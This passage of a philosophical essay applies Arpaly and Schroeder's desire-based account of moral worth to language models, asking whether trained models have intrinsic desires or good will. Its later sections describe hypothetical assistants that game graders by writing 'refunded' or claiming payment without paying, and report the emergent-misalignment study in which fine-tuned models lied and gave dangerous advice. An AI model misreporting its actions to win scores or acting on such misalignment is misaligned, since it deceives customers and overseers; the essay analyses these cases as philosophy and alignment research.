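- Complete good will is wanting the right or the good for its own sake while thinking of it in the correct terms.
- Partial good will is wanting one part of it in the same way.
- Ill will is the corresponding desire for what is wrong or bad, and it too can be complete or partial.
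- Moral indifference is a lack of good will.

The stronger the desire, the more good will or ill will a person has. A person deserves praise for a right act to the extent that it manifests good will, and blame for a wrong act to the extent that it manifests ill will or indifference. To deserve praise, she must act on her good will, not merely have it while doing something right.

Praise and blame are therefore not symmetrical. A person can deserve blame merely for lacking good will, as Jeanne does when she lets off steam at Joseph, but no one deserves praise merely for lacking ill will.

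Virtue, unlike praise, depends on a person's desires as a whole. A virtuous person has a good deal of good will and no ill will. Holton points out that by this standard, someone who has a strong desire to do harm but always controls it is not virtuous, because her ill will is stronger than her good will. She can still deserve praise each time she holds back.

### What it means to conceive the right correctly

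The requirement of correct conceptualization excludes people who want to do what is in fact right but think of it in a way unrelated to its being right. Suppose utilitarians are correct that the right act is always the one that produces the most happiness. Complete good will is then an intrinsic desire for as much happiness as possible, and a person who has it must think of what she wants as happiness. Someone who intrinsically wants to do whatever his grandmother would have done does not have good will, even if his grandmother always did what produced the most happiness.

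If Kant's Formula of Humanity is correct, good will is instead a desire to treat people as ends and never merely as means. A person who wanted only to maximise happiness would not have it, even if she happened to do everything the formula requires. Ron, the extremist who spares Tamara because he wants to do what is right, would not have it either. He does not think of his act in terms of what rightness consists in according to the correct theory.

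Holton tests the requirement by imagining a Huck who instead wants, for its own sake, never to turn a friend in to the authorities. A friend might be planning something dreadful that the authorities could prevent, so this is not the right thing to want in general. Holton concludes that this Huck would not deserve praise. But whether he would depends on which moral theory is correct. If loyalty to friends is one of several basic duties, Huck wants part of what is right and has partial good will. A desire for one part can lead someone to do wrong when she cares nothing for the others, but the same is true of kindness.

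### Partial good will

If the account didn't recognise partial good will, almost no one would earn credit. Few people strongly desire the greatest total happiness, and fewer still want to treat humanity as an end under that description. But many people want their neighbours to be happy, and if utilitarianism is correct, their neighbours' happiness is part of what matters. Many also hate to see anyone deceived, and if Kantianism is correct, honesty is part of treating people as ends. Because these desires count as partial good will, such people can earn credit even if they have no moral theory.

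The idea is clearest when a moral theory recognises several separate goods. Clancy imagines a theory on which people ought to promote both happiness and scientific knowledge. A researcher who looks for a cancer cure only because it will make people happier wants one of these goods and is indifferent to the other, but she still deserves at least some praise.

It is harder to say what counts as a part when one moral feature explains another. In Clancy's main example, Elaine, a utilitarian CIA agent, refuses an order to torture a prisoner, partly because she does not want to cause pain, and loses her career. Clancy assumes for the example that Kantianism is correct, so torture is wrong because it treats the prisoner merely as a means. Clancy also assumes that inflicting pain on someone always treats him that way. Elaine cares about the prisoner's pain but not about whether she is using him.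 Clancy argues that existing accounts of this kind do not settle whether she desires the actual good.

Hurka, who is broadly sympathetic to the book, also asks which concepts good will requires, since moral theories disagree about what makes acts right. If only the most basic property counts, Elaine gets no credit for refusing out of concern for the prisoner, even though refusing required a sacrifice. The same would be true of most compassionate people if Kantianism were correct. But counting any feature that helps to make an act wrong is too generous. Suppose the torture would use electric current. An agent who refused only because he intrinsically disliked seeing current pass through skin would also be avoiding something that helps to make the torture wrong, but he would deserve no credit.

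The account needs a boundary somewhere between caring about the prisoner's pain and disliking the current. One natural option is to require that the agent care about something that matters to the victim. Elaine would then have partial good will, and the man who dislikes the current would not. But the definition of partial good will does not include this requirement, and a defender of the account would have to show that the correct moral theory supports it.

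Clancy describes a similar problem with factual and moral mistakes. George bombs an empty abortion clinic because he wants to save persons from death and believes that fetuses are persons. The example assumes that being a person depends on certain psychological properties, whereas George thinks it depends on having a complete human genome. One could compare him to a rescuer who risks her life to reach an empty raft because she wants to save people and is wrong only about whether anyone is there. George, however, may also be wrong about what makes someone a person. If so, he wants to save anything with a human genome, which is not the good correctly conceptualized.

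It is just as hard to tell when someone is indifferent. Newman, a psychopath, defrauds people of their savings. He knows that he is harming them but does not understand that they have rights. If the fraud is wrong because it harms them, he is plainly indifferent to what makes it wrong. If it is wrong because it violates their rights, he may be more like a lumberjack who has no idea that trees suffer, since it is unclear how he could show indifference to something he does not know about.

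### Whether the right concepts bring reason back in

Badhwar (2016), in *Comments on In Praise of Desire*, takes the book's central claim to be that intrinsic desires, rather than deliberation or the recognition of reasons, ultimately rationalize what people do. Yet people need some understanding to think of what they want in the right way. Many virtue ethicists also require understanding for praise, holding that a person must know what is right as well as want it. Badhwar points out that Rosalind Hursthouse, a leading virtue ethicist, devotes a chapter to arguing that a virtuous person thinks, feels and acts for the right reason.

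Arpaly and Schroeder can accept that good will needs concepts. According to Schroeder, beliefs and desires get their content from the same capacities to represent things. You cannot want your friend to be happy unless you can represent happiness, but you can represent it without concluding that you have a reason to promote it. Hurka therefore calls their way of thinking about the right "plain" rather than intellectualist.

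How well this answer works depends on which moral theory is correct. A small child can use the concepts of pain and happiness, but respect is a harder concept. Wanting people to treat Jim with respect arguably means wanting them to treat him as he is entitled to be treated, which is already close to a moral judgment. If Huck needs the concept of respect to have good will, he has done more moral thinking than his opinions about slavery suggest, and Singh's view that he tacitly makes a moral judgment becomes more plausible. If he needs only to want Jim not to suffer, his good will involves no such judgment.

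Some critics might also think that an account of virtue should cover traits such as wit and prudence, which do not seem to be desires for the right or the good. Arpaly and Schroeder explain in a 2016 reply, which Clancy cites, that their account covers only moral virtue, so these traits fall outside it.

### Addiction and the difference between wanting and expecting

Addiction is a difficult case for anyone who identifies desire with the reward system. Arpaly and Schroeder compare a parent who leaves infant children in a freezing car overnight to take cocaine with one who does the same to watch a football match. Most people judge the cocaine user a little less harshly. But if addicts want drugs far more than they want to do right, the theory seems to imply that they are among the worst people.

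Arpaly and Schroeder reply that an addict's intrinsic desire is weaker than her behaviour suggests. Part of her behaviour comes from habit. The drug also floods the brain with dopamine, so the reward system's expected reward from the drug is always higher than the actual reward. Suppose the drug's reward value is 10, but false learning signals have pushed the expected value up to 40. The addict's craving then matches the 40, though her intrinsic desire is only 10. If blame depends on intrinsic desire, she deserves less blame than someone whose intrinsic desire is 40.

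Holton is not persuaded by either point. Habits such as tics are fairly easy to overcome once people notice them, whereas addictions are not, and cruelty does not become excusable when it becomes a habit. Holton thinks cravings are simply what strong, unsatisfied desires feel like, so in the example, an addict who craves the drug at 40 wants it at 40.

Pober reaches a similar conclusion from the theory itself. On his revised version, to desire something is to expect, through the reward system, that it will be rewarding. In the formula, desire therefore belongs with V, not r. His main argument is that a desire has to move us before we get what we want, but the system registers received reward only when we get it. Arpaly and Schroeder had already considered this option and rejected it, because predictions are true or false and desires are neither. Pober answers that a desire for sunshine tomorrow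 and a belief that it will be sunny tomorrow have the same content but differ in when we should give them up. A cloudy morning is a reason to give up the belief but not the desire.

Arpaly and Schroeder could reply to the argument from timing that what we find rewarding shapes our expectations, which in turn move us, so a desire can cause an act indirectly. But this reply does not help with new experiences. In Pober's example, Marge is disgusted by the idea of frog legs, tries them out of politeness and loves them. The original theory implies that she wanted frog legs all along, or at least wanted something they turned out to provide. It is more natural to think that she began to want them after trying them.

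The same question arises about good will. Suppose a man dreads visiting a dying neighbour and goes only because his wife asks him to, but at the bedside he finds that the neighbour's comfort matters to him. On the original theory he already had some good will towards his neighbour, while on Pober's he may have only just acquired it. On both theories he earns no moral credit for setting out, because the neighbour's comfort did not move him to go. The two theories therefore often give the same verdict on particular acts even when they differ about what a person wanted beforehand. Addiction is an exception, because on Pober's theory the inflated expectation is part of the desire and no longer provides an excuse.

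### Whether all desires belong to the reward system

Holton objects more broadly that Arpaly and Schroeder claim too much when they identify desire with the reward system. The evidence from Parkinson's disease suggests that desires need the dopamine system to produce action, but it does not show that all desires are located there. Some might come from our judgments about what would be best and use the dopamine system only to produce action. These might also be the desires that guide self-control, which scientists usually attribute to the prefrontal cortex.

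Holton adds that because the theory makes every act depend on a reward for the agent, it amounts to a kind of psychological egoism, the view that people always act for their own benefit. This charge is weaker, because it relies on the everyday meaning of "reward". In the technical sense, a stranger's recovery is a reward for you if representing it drives your learning. You need not gain anything from it or want it as a means to some gain.

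Koi objects that the reward system cannot distinguish authentic desires from those that circumstances have trained into us. According to Schroeder, a baby who intrinsically wants a full stomach can come to want its mother's presence intrinsically, because she is so often there when it is fed. If such an origin made a desire inauthentic, most attachments would look suspicious. But people also learn in this way to want whatever an oppressive upbringing rewards. Koi suggests that Arpaly and Schroeder could accept either that authenticity does not matter or that it depends on facts beyond the nature of desire.

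The neuroscience may also change. In their introduction to the collection *The Nature of Desire*, Lauria and Deonna invite readers to scrutinise the field's "dogmas", including the idea that the reward system is the key to understanding desire. Pober notes that some researchers doubt whether the brain circuits Schroeder identified compute reward, though he thinks the prediction-error model is safe.

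Much of the account of moral worth would survive if the reward theory were wrong because, as Hurka observes, the claims about virtue and praise are partly independent of that theory. They fit best with a desire-based account of acting for a reason and a way of distinguishing desires from mere impulses, but not necessarily the ones in the book. The reward theory may also be less closely tied to the brain than it first appears. Pober defines the reward system by its inputs, its outputs and the calculation that connects them, and identifies dopamine circuits only as what carries out that calculation in mammals. This leaves open whether something without a brain could have desires.

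## Whether a trained model has intrinsic desires

Engineers build programs that calculate rewards and prediction errors. If a reward system is anything with the right inputs, outputs and calculation, some of these programs may have intrinsic desires. A language model is a harder case because a separate training program calculates the rewards, and that program has usually stopped running by the time anyone uses the model.

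### A program in a maze

A program can learn to find its way out of a simulated maze. When it detects that it has reached the exit, a line of its code sets the reward to 10. The program subtracts the expected reward from this and uses the difference to revise its reward estimates for the squares that led there. Next time, it heads for those squares sooner. Reaching the exit plays the same role in this program as apple juice does in a monkey's brain, so on Arpaly and Schroeder's theory, the program intrinsically wants to reach the exit.

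Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents and that systems trained by supervised learning are not. Both kinds learn to give particular outputs for particular inputs, which satisfies a criterion of agency that Butlin takes from the philosopher Fred Dretske. But reinforcement learning is also sensitive to what an output leads to. A program that labels photographs gets the same next photograph whatever it answers, whereas a program in a maze changes what it sees next by turning left. The maze program can learn to take a long corridor because the exit is at the end. By this standard, pretraining on text presumably does not make a language model an agent, but later reinforcement learning might.

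Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024), in *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, describe a game-playing agent that is meant to maximise a human player's enjoyment. The player gives feedback, and positive feedback makes the agent more likely to act the same way again. They conclude that, on the reward theory, the agent intrinsically wants positive feedback. This is not quite what its designers intended, since a polite player may give positive feedback on a dull game. Good will requires an intrinsic desire for something good, so even if a program has an intrinsic desire, it may still lack good will.

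### The taxi driver and the self-driving taxi

Altehenger and colleagues use the reward theory to argue that some AI systems can deserve blame. In their example, Travis drives a taxi and cares only about profit. He has learned that it usually pays to obey traffic rules, but that breaking them can pay better when nobody is watching. One night he finds a man lying in a lane too narrow to drive around him, and stopping or turning back would take time. It is dark and his passengers are deep in conversation, so he runs the man over.

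Tesber is a self-driving taxi whose main goal is also profit. It has learned the same things about traffic rules, and it monitors its passengers as well as the road. In the same lane, it works out that running the man over is the most efficient option, so it runs him over.

Travis is ruthless, and it is fitting to disapprove of him for what he did. Altehenger and colleagues think the same response fits Tesber, and not just as a figure of speech. They mean a modest kind of blame, made up of a negative moral evaluation and disapproval, which does not imply that Tesber deserves punishment. Their argument has four steps:

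1. An agent is blameworthy for an act if its lack of an intrinsic desire for the right or the good, or for part of it, explains the act.
2. Tesber can have intrinsic desires. If profit triggers the signal from which it learns, then it intrinsically wants profit.
3. Tesber has no intrinsic desire to avoid killing people, since profit is all it wants on the road. Such a desire would be partial good will.
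4. The lack of this desire explains why Tesber drives on.

The fourth step needs support, because countless absent things would have changed the outcome. When crops fail for lack of rain, they would also have survived if aliens had given every creature on Earth eternal life, but nobody would say the crops failed because the aliens stayed away. Arpaly and Schroeder therefore require that the missing thing would have made a difference in a nearby possible world, roughly a way things could easily have gone. Rain could easily have fallen. Similarly, Tesber's designers could easily have given it a desire not to kill, or it could have learned one, and then it would have stopped.

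Altehenger and colleagues use this condition to answer the objection that their view also makes toddlers, dogs and rattlesnakes blameworthy. Biology prevents these creatures from having sophisticated moral desires, so there is no nearby world in which they have them. Even if the view did imply that a dog is blameworthy, this would be less strange than it sounds, because the blame is so modest.

But under the condition, two taxis that run the man over after identical calculations could differ in blameworthiness. If engineers could easily have given only the first taxi a different goal, then only the first taxi's lack of concern would explain what it did, so only that taxi would be blameworthy on these grounds. Yet how easily someone could have changed a taxi has little to do with how ruthless it is. Under the condition, a human driver whose callousness was too deep-rooted to have easily been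 different would also escape the blame that Travis deserves.

Some people will find the conclusion so counterintuitive that they reject the theories behind it. Altehenger and colleagues reply that it would still be interesting if a leading account of blame or desire failed because of what it implies about machines. Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä object that robots resemble victims of manipulation, because engineers design their characters. Altehenger and colleagues answer that Travis would be just as ruthless if evil neuroscientists had made him so, though that history might make it unfair to punish him.

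The account also applies to praise. Under it, a healthcare robot that acts on an intrinsic desire to relieve suffering shows partial good will, and a combat drone that intrinsically wants to kill people shows ill will.

Praise is harder to justify than blame, because it requires a desire to be present, while blame requires only that one be missing. But the second step matters for blame too. A falling rock has no desire to avoid killing people, yet nobody calls it ruthless, because it could not easily have had desires at all. Altehenger and colleagues stipulate that Tesber has a working reward mechanism, but it is disputed whether a language model has one while it is in use.

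### Where the reward calculation happens

Developers often train language models with some version of a rule called the policy gradient. In its basic form, the rule is

new weights = old weights + α × (R − b) × ∇ log π

π is the probability the model gave to the reply it produced, and ∇ log π is the direction in which to change the weights to make that reply more probable. R is the reply's score, b is a typical score, and α sets the size of the step. The update makes a reply more likely if it scores above b and less likely if it scores below.

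Suppose a toy refund assistant has a single weight, w, and repays overcharged customers with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−w)). It starts with w = 0, so it repays half the time. A grader gives 1 for a repayment and 0 for keeping the money. With b = 0 and α = 1, each repayment raises w by 1 minus the current probability, and keeping the money leaves w unchanged. Three repayments have the following effect:

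| Repayment | Probability before | Score | Change in w | New w | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1 | +0.50 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 1 | +0.38 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 1 | +0.29 | 1.17 | 0.76 |

The grader computes the score after the assistant has acted, and the assistant never receives it as an input. The score does not appear in the formula for the probability of repaying either. The assistant therefore needs no representation of the score or of whose money it is. If training stops here, the reward's only remaining effect is that w is 1.17 instead of 0. The assistant will repay 76% of the time, and further repayments will not change this rate. The numbers would be the same whether the grader gave a score of 1 because the customer had a claim to the money or because she was pleased.

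A real model has far more weights and may well represent all of these things, but that does not mean it wants what the grader rewards. In the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, the AI researcher Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout, argues that reward strengthens the computations that led to it and need not become something the system wants. When you enjoy a pizza, the reward in your brain strengthens thoughts such as "the pizza shop is nearby", even if you never thought about reward. Similarly, suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot whenever the robot puts trash in a can. This strengthens the robot's ways of recognising and moving trash. The robot could later learn what the button does and still have no interest in pressing it.

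In 2022, TurnTrout believed that a system early in training was no more likely to think about reward than about the colour of the walls. TurnTrout later conceded in a note that this overlooked language models. They can already think about reward after pretraining, so reinforcement learning may strengthen those thoughts, though whether it does is an empirical question.

The robot is an awkward case for the reward theory. The button press drives its learning, so the theory might seem to imply that the robot intrinsically wants the button pressed. Yet it acts as if it wants the trash in the can and doesn't care about the button. Arpaly and Schroeder could reply that the reward has to come from the system's own representation of something, whereas here it comes from a person who sees that the trash is in the can and presses the button. But then the robot has no intrinsic desire for either the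 button press or the trash being in the can.

### Whether fixed weights rule out desire

The same reasoning applies to most language models in use. On the reward theory, to want something is to represent it in a way that can drive learning, and nothing a deployed model represents changes its weights. Pober compares desire to a light bulb. A sleeping person still has the bulb, though it is unlit, while a deployed model seems to lack one.

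Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) argue more broadly, in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, that current AI systems lack even basic agency. This is partly because the systems remain static and pursue objectives that others have set, while a bacterium continually adjusts to its surroundings to survive. Calling current systems static underrates models that write code, test it and change their plans when it fails, although a system can change its plans and still pursue the same objective.

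People can want things even when they cannot learn. If a drug stopped all reward learning in a man's brain for an afternoon, he would still want his daughter to be well. However, the drug would leave in place the structures that treat her welfare as a reward and block only their effect on learning. A model would be in a similar position if it contained its own grader and someone had switched off the grader's output.

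If the training program counts as part of the agent, then the agent does learn from reward. This view is more plausible when a company regularly retrains its model on recent conversations. But the larger system also includes the company's graders, and the question was about the model that answers the customer. The graders are no more part of that model than a trainer who decides when a dog gets a biscuit is part of the dog. The dog wants the biscuit because its own brain treats biscuits as rewards, whereas a model can be trained without anything in it treating a high score as a reward.

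A better reply is that models keep learning within a conversation. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), use this to answer an argument that models lack beliefs. The argument relies on the philosopher Grace Helton's view that nobody has a belief unless they can change it in response to strong evidence, which fixed weights might seem to prevent. But a model will often do better at giving Marie Curie's nationality if the prompt includes Einstein's and Gandhi's, even though its weights don't change. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that models can change their minds within a session.

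On the reward theory, desire requires more than learning from examples, because a reward has to drive the learning. Suppose a refund assistant becomes more apologetic after an angry message. It may have taken the anger as information about what the customer wants, which would not count as reward-driven learning. The change would count if the assistant treated the customer's calm as a reward and became more likely to repeat whatever brought it about. A model's ability to learn from examples does not show that it learns from rewards in this way.

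In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) found something closer to a reward system in models that had finished training. They trained a small network to predict from a model's internal activity whether the model would answer a question correctly. Less than 1% of the neurons, which they call value neurons, were enough for the prediction. Other neurons, which they call dopamine neurons, track prediction errors. In one example, a dopamine neuron's activity peaked when the model found a key step in a solution, and another example showed a dip when the model made a logical mistake.

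Xu and colleagues then silenced the top 1% of a model's value neurons in one layer at a time. The model's accuracy on mathematics problems fell from 75.2% to an average of 20.3% across four layers, while silencing random neurons left it at 74.6%. In the one layer where they compared different kinds of task, factual recall hardly changed. They call this evidence preliminary, partly because the selected neurons may overlap with those that have unusually large activity.

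These neurons seem to carry information about how likely the model is to succeed, but that doesn't show that the model wants to succeed, since a bookmaker can estimate a horse's chances without caring whether it wins. On Arpaly and Schroeder's theory, the model would also have to learn from the prediction error, and Xu and colleagues do not show that it does. Their finding fits better with Pober's revision, which identifies desire with the reward system's expectations. Even on Pober's view, the desire would be for correct answers, not for customers to have what is theirs.

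On the original reward theory, a language model with fixed weights probably has no intrinsic desires, so it would lack the good will that moral worth requires, whatever it did with the refund. But this may be a reason to doubt the theory. Suppose a woman lost her reward system and went on looking after her children exactly as before. Most people would say that she still wanted them to be well. Arpaly and Schroeder could answer that she only seems to want this, just as a liquid can look and taste like water without being H₂O, but this answer is harder to accept in her case.

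### What other theories of desire imply

On the standard dispositional view, you desire something if you are disposed to do whatever you believe will bring it about, and the desire is intrinsic if it does not depend on a more basic one. Altehenger and colleagues argue that Tesber qualifies, because it tends to do whatever it represents as an efficient means to profit. One could object that Tesber has no real beliefs, since its representations play no part in producing speech. Altehenger and colleagues reply that this would also rule out desires in animals, infants and people with severe aphasia. The objection does not apply to a language model, because it does produce speech.

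Fixed weights don't rule out intrinsic desires on this view, because a disposition can stay the same for years. In *Intelligent capacities in artificial systems*, however, Kasirzadeh and McGeer distinguish the dispositions of objects from the abilities of agents. A vase doesn't become fragile through practice, but a dog learns to sit on command through practice and feedback, and the ability fades if nobody keeps up the training. They argue that reinforcement learning gives machines the kind of abilities agents have. A model with fixed weights acquired its abilities through training, as the dog did, but it keeps them without further training, as the vase keeps its fragility.

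A disposition may also not be enough for desire. In one example, a man is disposed to turn on every radio he sees, but many philosophers deny that he wants the radios on. Lauria and Deonna contrast the motivational view with an evaluative one, on which to desire something is to represent it as good. A model can write that honesty is good, but the evaluative theorists they discuss do not equate desire with such a judgment. One of these theorists describes desire as a felt need, and on that version whether a model has desires depends on whether it feels anything.

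According to teleofunctional theories, desires are states whose function is to cause certain behaviour. In animals, these functions come from evolution or learning. Altehenger and colleagues argue that functions can also come from a designer's intentions, since otherwise even an android with exactly our behaviour and information processing would have no desires. A model keeps its functions after training, just as a clock keeps its function when nobody winds it. But designers may intend a refund assistant to return people's money while training selects for whatever earns high scores. Defenders of the theory then have to decide whether the designers' intention or the training determines what the assistant desires.

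In slides from 2026, de Font Reaulx treats reward signals as evidence about value rather than as the system's goal. On this view, basic value is a quantity inside the system that regulates motivation in proportion to its size. People can revise their values by inference as well as by reward. For example, someone who wants a donut might want it less after reading that it has 600 calories. In the refund case, this suggests looking for a quantity inside the assistant that grows with the size of the customer's claim and makes repayment more likely. A model with fixed weights could contain such a quantity.

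Interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs and desires if these best explain what it does, whatever is going on inside it. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing*, points out that people converse for reasons, such as wanting to know something. An interpretationist can ask whether any wants explain a model's replies equally well. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, discuss models that invent names for new things, which would be easy to explain if the models had intentions. They stress that an interpretationist can ascribe such attitudes without assuming the system is conscious.

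Goldstein and Levinstein find better evidence in models' behaviour. Coding agents break an objective into parts, write and test code, and try something else when a plan fails, so it is natural to say they want to meet the user's specification. But the user supplies that goal, and many agents start each session with no memory of the last. Their behaviour may also come from a patchwork of training and instructions instead of a single set of goals.

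They think the most serious problem is that a small change of wording can lead a model to behave very differently. They suggest that each session may produce a separate agent, so that one wants to win at chess and another wants to write a poem, or that a stable aim, such as pleasing the user, may explain all of this varied behaviour. They leave open whether models have desires. If the aim of pleasing the user explained the refund, the assistant would have a desire but no good will, like Kant's shopkeeper.

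### Whether models have stable preferences

Kasirzadeh and McGeer distinguish the strength of a disposition from its robustness. A dog that nearly always sits when its master tells it to, but ignores everyone else, has a strong but not very robust disposition to sit. Several recent studies measure one or the other in models' choices.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) sets out conditions that a model's word probabilities must meet before they count as stable preferences. These include that the model picks from the options on offer and that it gives two labels for the same option the same probability. If options A and B are both a $20 refund and a model picks A 80% of the time, it is responding to the letter or its position. That choice shows no preference about refunds, so it is not evidence that the model has an intrinsic desire.

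Models differ greatly in how robust their preferences are. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) gave 30 models choices between short-term and long-term options, changing the order, the labels and the framing. In the clearest cases, swapping one pair of labels for another made little difference to most models. But across eight framings, some models' choices shifted by more than 20 percentage points while others barely moved. If a model's concern for customers varied this much with the framing, it would be shallow at best, which is relevant to the requirement of depth.

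Other results look more consistent. Anthropic's 2025 welfare assessment of its Claude 4 models (quoted in Daily Nous 2025) reports that, in several kinds of experiment, Claude tended to avoid tasks that might contribute to real harm and to choose creative work, helping people or discussing philosophy. An aversion to harm is the kind of attitude that could count as partial good will. But these choices do not show whether Claude cares about the people who would be harmed or has only learned to avoid a type of task, so they leave open whether it meets the requirement of caring about people's welfare for its own sake.

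Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, gave seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, many choices between pairs of outcomes. Some outcomes were numbers of lives saved in various countries, religions or animal species, and others were political policies. Using a method from Mazeika and colleagues (2025), they fitted a ranking to each model's choices. On average, the rankings predicted 94.4% of the choices not used in the fitting.

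*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) criticises this method because it assumes a single ranking plus random noise. If that were correct, the choices would obey strong stochastic transitivity. For example, a model that picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time would pick A over C at least 80% of the time. The study found significant violations in every model and dataset it tested, and no single ranking with independent noise could explain them. This is compatible with Zhou and Ackerman's 94.4%, since one ranking can predict most choices correctly and still get their probabilities systematically wrong.

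Inconsistent choices do not prove that a model has no preferences. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) points out that people also choose differently when they face the same tradeoff twice. A person with a fixed ranking may make errors, and a rational person's preferences may vary. Inconsistent choices are evidence against a single stable set of desires, but the model could still have several sets, each coherent on its own.

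Zhou and Ackerman also tested whether models work harder for what they prefer. The models wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents and translations from Chinese for an imaginary competition. If a model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Three AI judges, without knowing the outcomes, compared the entries written for each. In further tests, they urged models to make an effort, called them "world-class" instead of "skilled", or attached a harmful outcome. The table gives the percentage of comparisons, excluding ties, in which the judges preferred the entry written under the condition named first.

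| Comparison | All tasks | Essays | Grant abstracts | Incident reports | Translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome, not dispreferred | 51.2 | 50.2 | 53.8 | 52.7 | 47.9 |
| Urged to make an effort, not urged | 76.8 | 84.0 | 80.6 | 80.7 | 61.8 |
| "World-class", not "skilled" | 61.2 | 74.4 | 60.8 | 55.1 | 54.4 |
| Harmful outcome, not no outcome | 40.5 | 40.8 | 29.9 | 46.9 | 44.4 |

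The models wrote better when urged to, so they were capable of it, but they did not reliably write better for the outcomes they ranked highly. Their results for those outcomes were not reliably different from the 50% expected by chance. This bears on the requirement that the relevant fact must move the agent. A model may consistently say that it would rather save more lives and yet not be moved by the prospect of saving them.

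The models may still have preferences that they do not let affect this kind of task, just as a conscientious translator would not do worse work because she cared less about the sponsor's cause. They may also not believe in the sponsor. Zhou and Ackerman note that Slama and colleagues (2026) found that models' preferences predict their refusals and their advice about donations, though the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. Preferences might matter more in a refund decision, which is more like a choice between outcomes than like an essay.

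The harmful outcomes did make the models' work worse, possibly because the models cared about the potential victims. But Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained models to avoid, so a learned aversion to certain subjects would also explain the result.

### The wants of a character

A language model can write as a generous clerk in one conversation and as a miser in the next, and perhaps only these characters want anything, just as Othello wants Desdemona dead but the actor playing him does not. Goldstein and Levinstein's idea of a separate agent for each session is similar. The evidence for several preference rankings would also make sense if models moved between characters with consistent preferences, although there could be other explanations. Zhou and Ackerman's experiment may fit this idea too, since models wrote better when told they were world-class writers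 but not when offered outcomes they had said they preferred.

The comparison with acting is imperfect. An actor has desires of his own that explain why he took the part, but a model may have none apart from the character's. A model playing an honest clerk can also really return the customer's $20, whereas an actor only hands over stage money.

On a dispositional or interpretationist theory, the clerk's concern could be real while it guides what the system does. It could then meet the requirement that the customer's claim matter for its own sake, even if the same weights could also produce a miser. The reward theory would still require the clerk to treat the customer's having her money as a reward. But if one line of instructions can replace the clerk with the miser, crediting the model in general with the clerk's honesty would be misleading.

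## What training makes a model aim at: good will or a substitute

Good will requires a desire for the right or the good, so a model could have desires and still lack good will. Suppose a refund assistant has desires, whether its own or those of the honest clerk it plays. Training may have made it want customers to have what is theirs. But in training, returning people's money also pleased customers, followed the shop's written policy, and earned high scores, and the assistant may want one of these instead. A substitute aim like this leads to right acts only while the right act also serves that aim.

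### Four aims behind the same refunds

Suppose the developers train the assistant only on complaints about real overcharges. The shop's policy covers errors that customers report. A grading program compares each case file with the order, and gives a point if the file says "refunded" exactly when the shop has overcharged the customer. Four assistants with different aims would all repay these customers and earn perfect scores, but they would behave differently in other cases.

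| Case | Wants customers to have what is theirs | Wants customers' approval | Wants high scores | Wants to conform to the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A customer complains about a real overcharge | Repays | Repays | Repays | Repays |
| A customer angrily demands $20 to which she has no claim | Refuses | Pays | Refuses | Refuses |
| A former customer, who can no longer rate the shop, has overlooked an overcharge, and no grader will see the file | Repays | Does nothing | Does nothing | Does nothing |
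| The payment system is down, but the assistant can still edit the file | Explains the delay and pays later | Says it has paid | Writes "refunded" | Explains the delay and pays later |

If every training case is like the first, the scores don't favour one aim over another. Developers can add cases like the second, in which wanting approval leads to low scores, and training will tend to weaken that aim. But no scored case can count against wanting high scores, because an assistant with that aim gives whatever reply it expects the grader to favour. The third case would expose this aim, but it isn't scored.

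This does not make a desire for high scores likely. The robot in TurnTrout's example could learn to put trash in a can without wanting anyone to press the reward button. But an assistant that wanted high scores and one that wanted customers to have their money could finish training with the same perfect record.

The assistant that wants approval deserves no more moral credit for acting rightly than Kant's shopkeeper, who charges fair prices because it is good for business. In its training cases, as on a larger scale in the invisible-hand world, a motive other than good will still leads to right actions.

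Wanting a customer's approval is different from wanting her to be pleased. If happiness is part of the good, an assistant that wants her to be pleased for her own sake has partial good will. That assistant would repay the former customer in the third case, since she would be glad to get the $20 even though she can't rate anyone for it.

### The drilled soldier

A model might also behave well without aiming at anything beyond the behaviour. Arpaly borrows Aristotle's case of a soldier so skilled that war doesn't frighten him. He may defend his city as reliably as a brave man would, but Arpaly holds that "merely well-drilled actions do not express courage". Aristotle's brave man defends the city because he cares more about what is right than about his life. The toy assistant with a single weight was purely drilled, since nothing in it represented whose money it was.

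Conduct produced by training can still express concern. Arpaly imagines a teacher who is indifferent to his students until he reads *Up the Down Staircase*, a novel about a school, and comes to care about them deeply. His devotion is a few months old and was caused by a book, but Arpaly sees no reason to think it shallower than the devotion of a teacher who has cared for decades. Training could similarly give a model a concern, or it could give it only a routine.

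The difference between good will and a substitute should show in situations that training did not cover. In his essay *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki calls generalization the fundamental challenge of alignment, because the values reinforced in training may not carry over to new situations (quoted in Reece, *Alignment and distrust*, 2026). Researchers have studied generalization by changing the apparent reason for a behaviour while leaving the behaviour almost the same.

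### Insecure code and the reasons for writing it

In the best-known experiment, Betley and colleagues (2025) further trained language models on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code with security flaws, without any warning. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) recount in *Conditional misalignment* that the models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. Nadaf (2026) reports in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that it affected 20% of answers to eight selected questions, but only 6% of answers to 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance.

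In a second version, the assistant wrote the same flawed code, but the user had requested it for a legitimate purpose, such as a class on secure programming. Models trained on this version did not become broadly misaligned. Betley and colleagues suggested that, given the request, the assistant could have written the code without malice.

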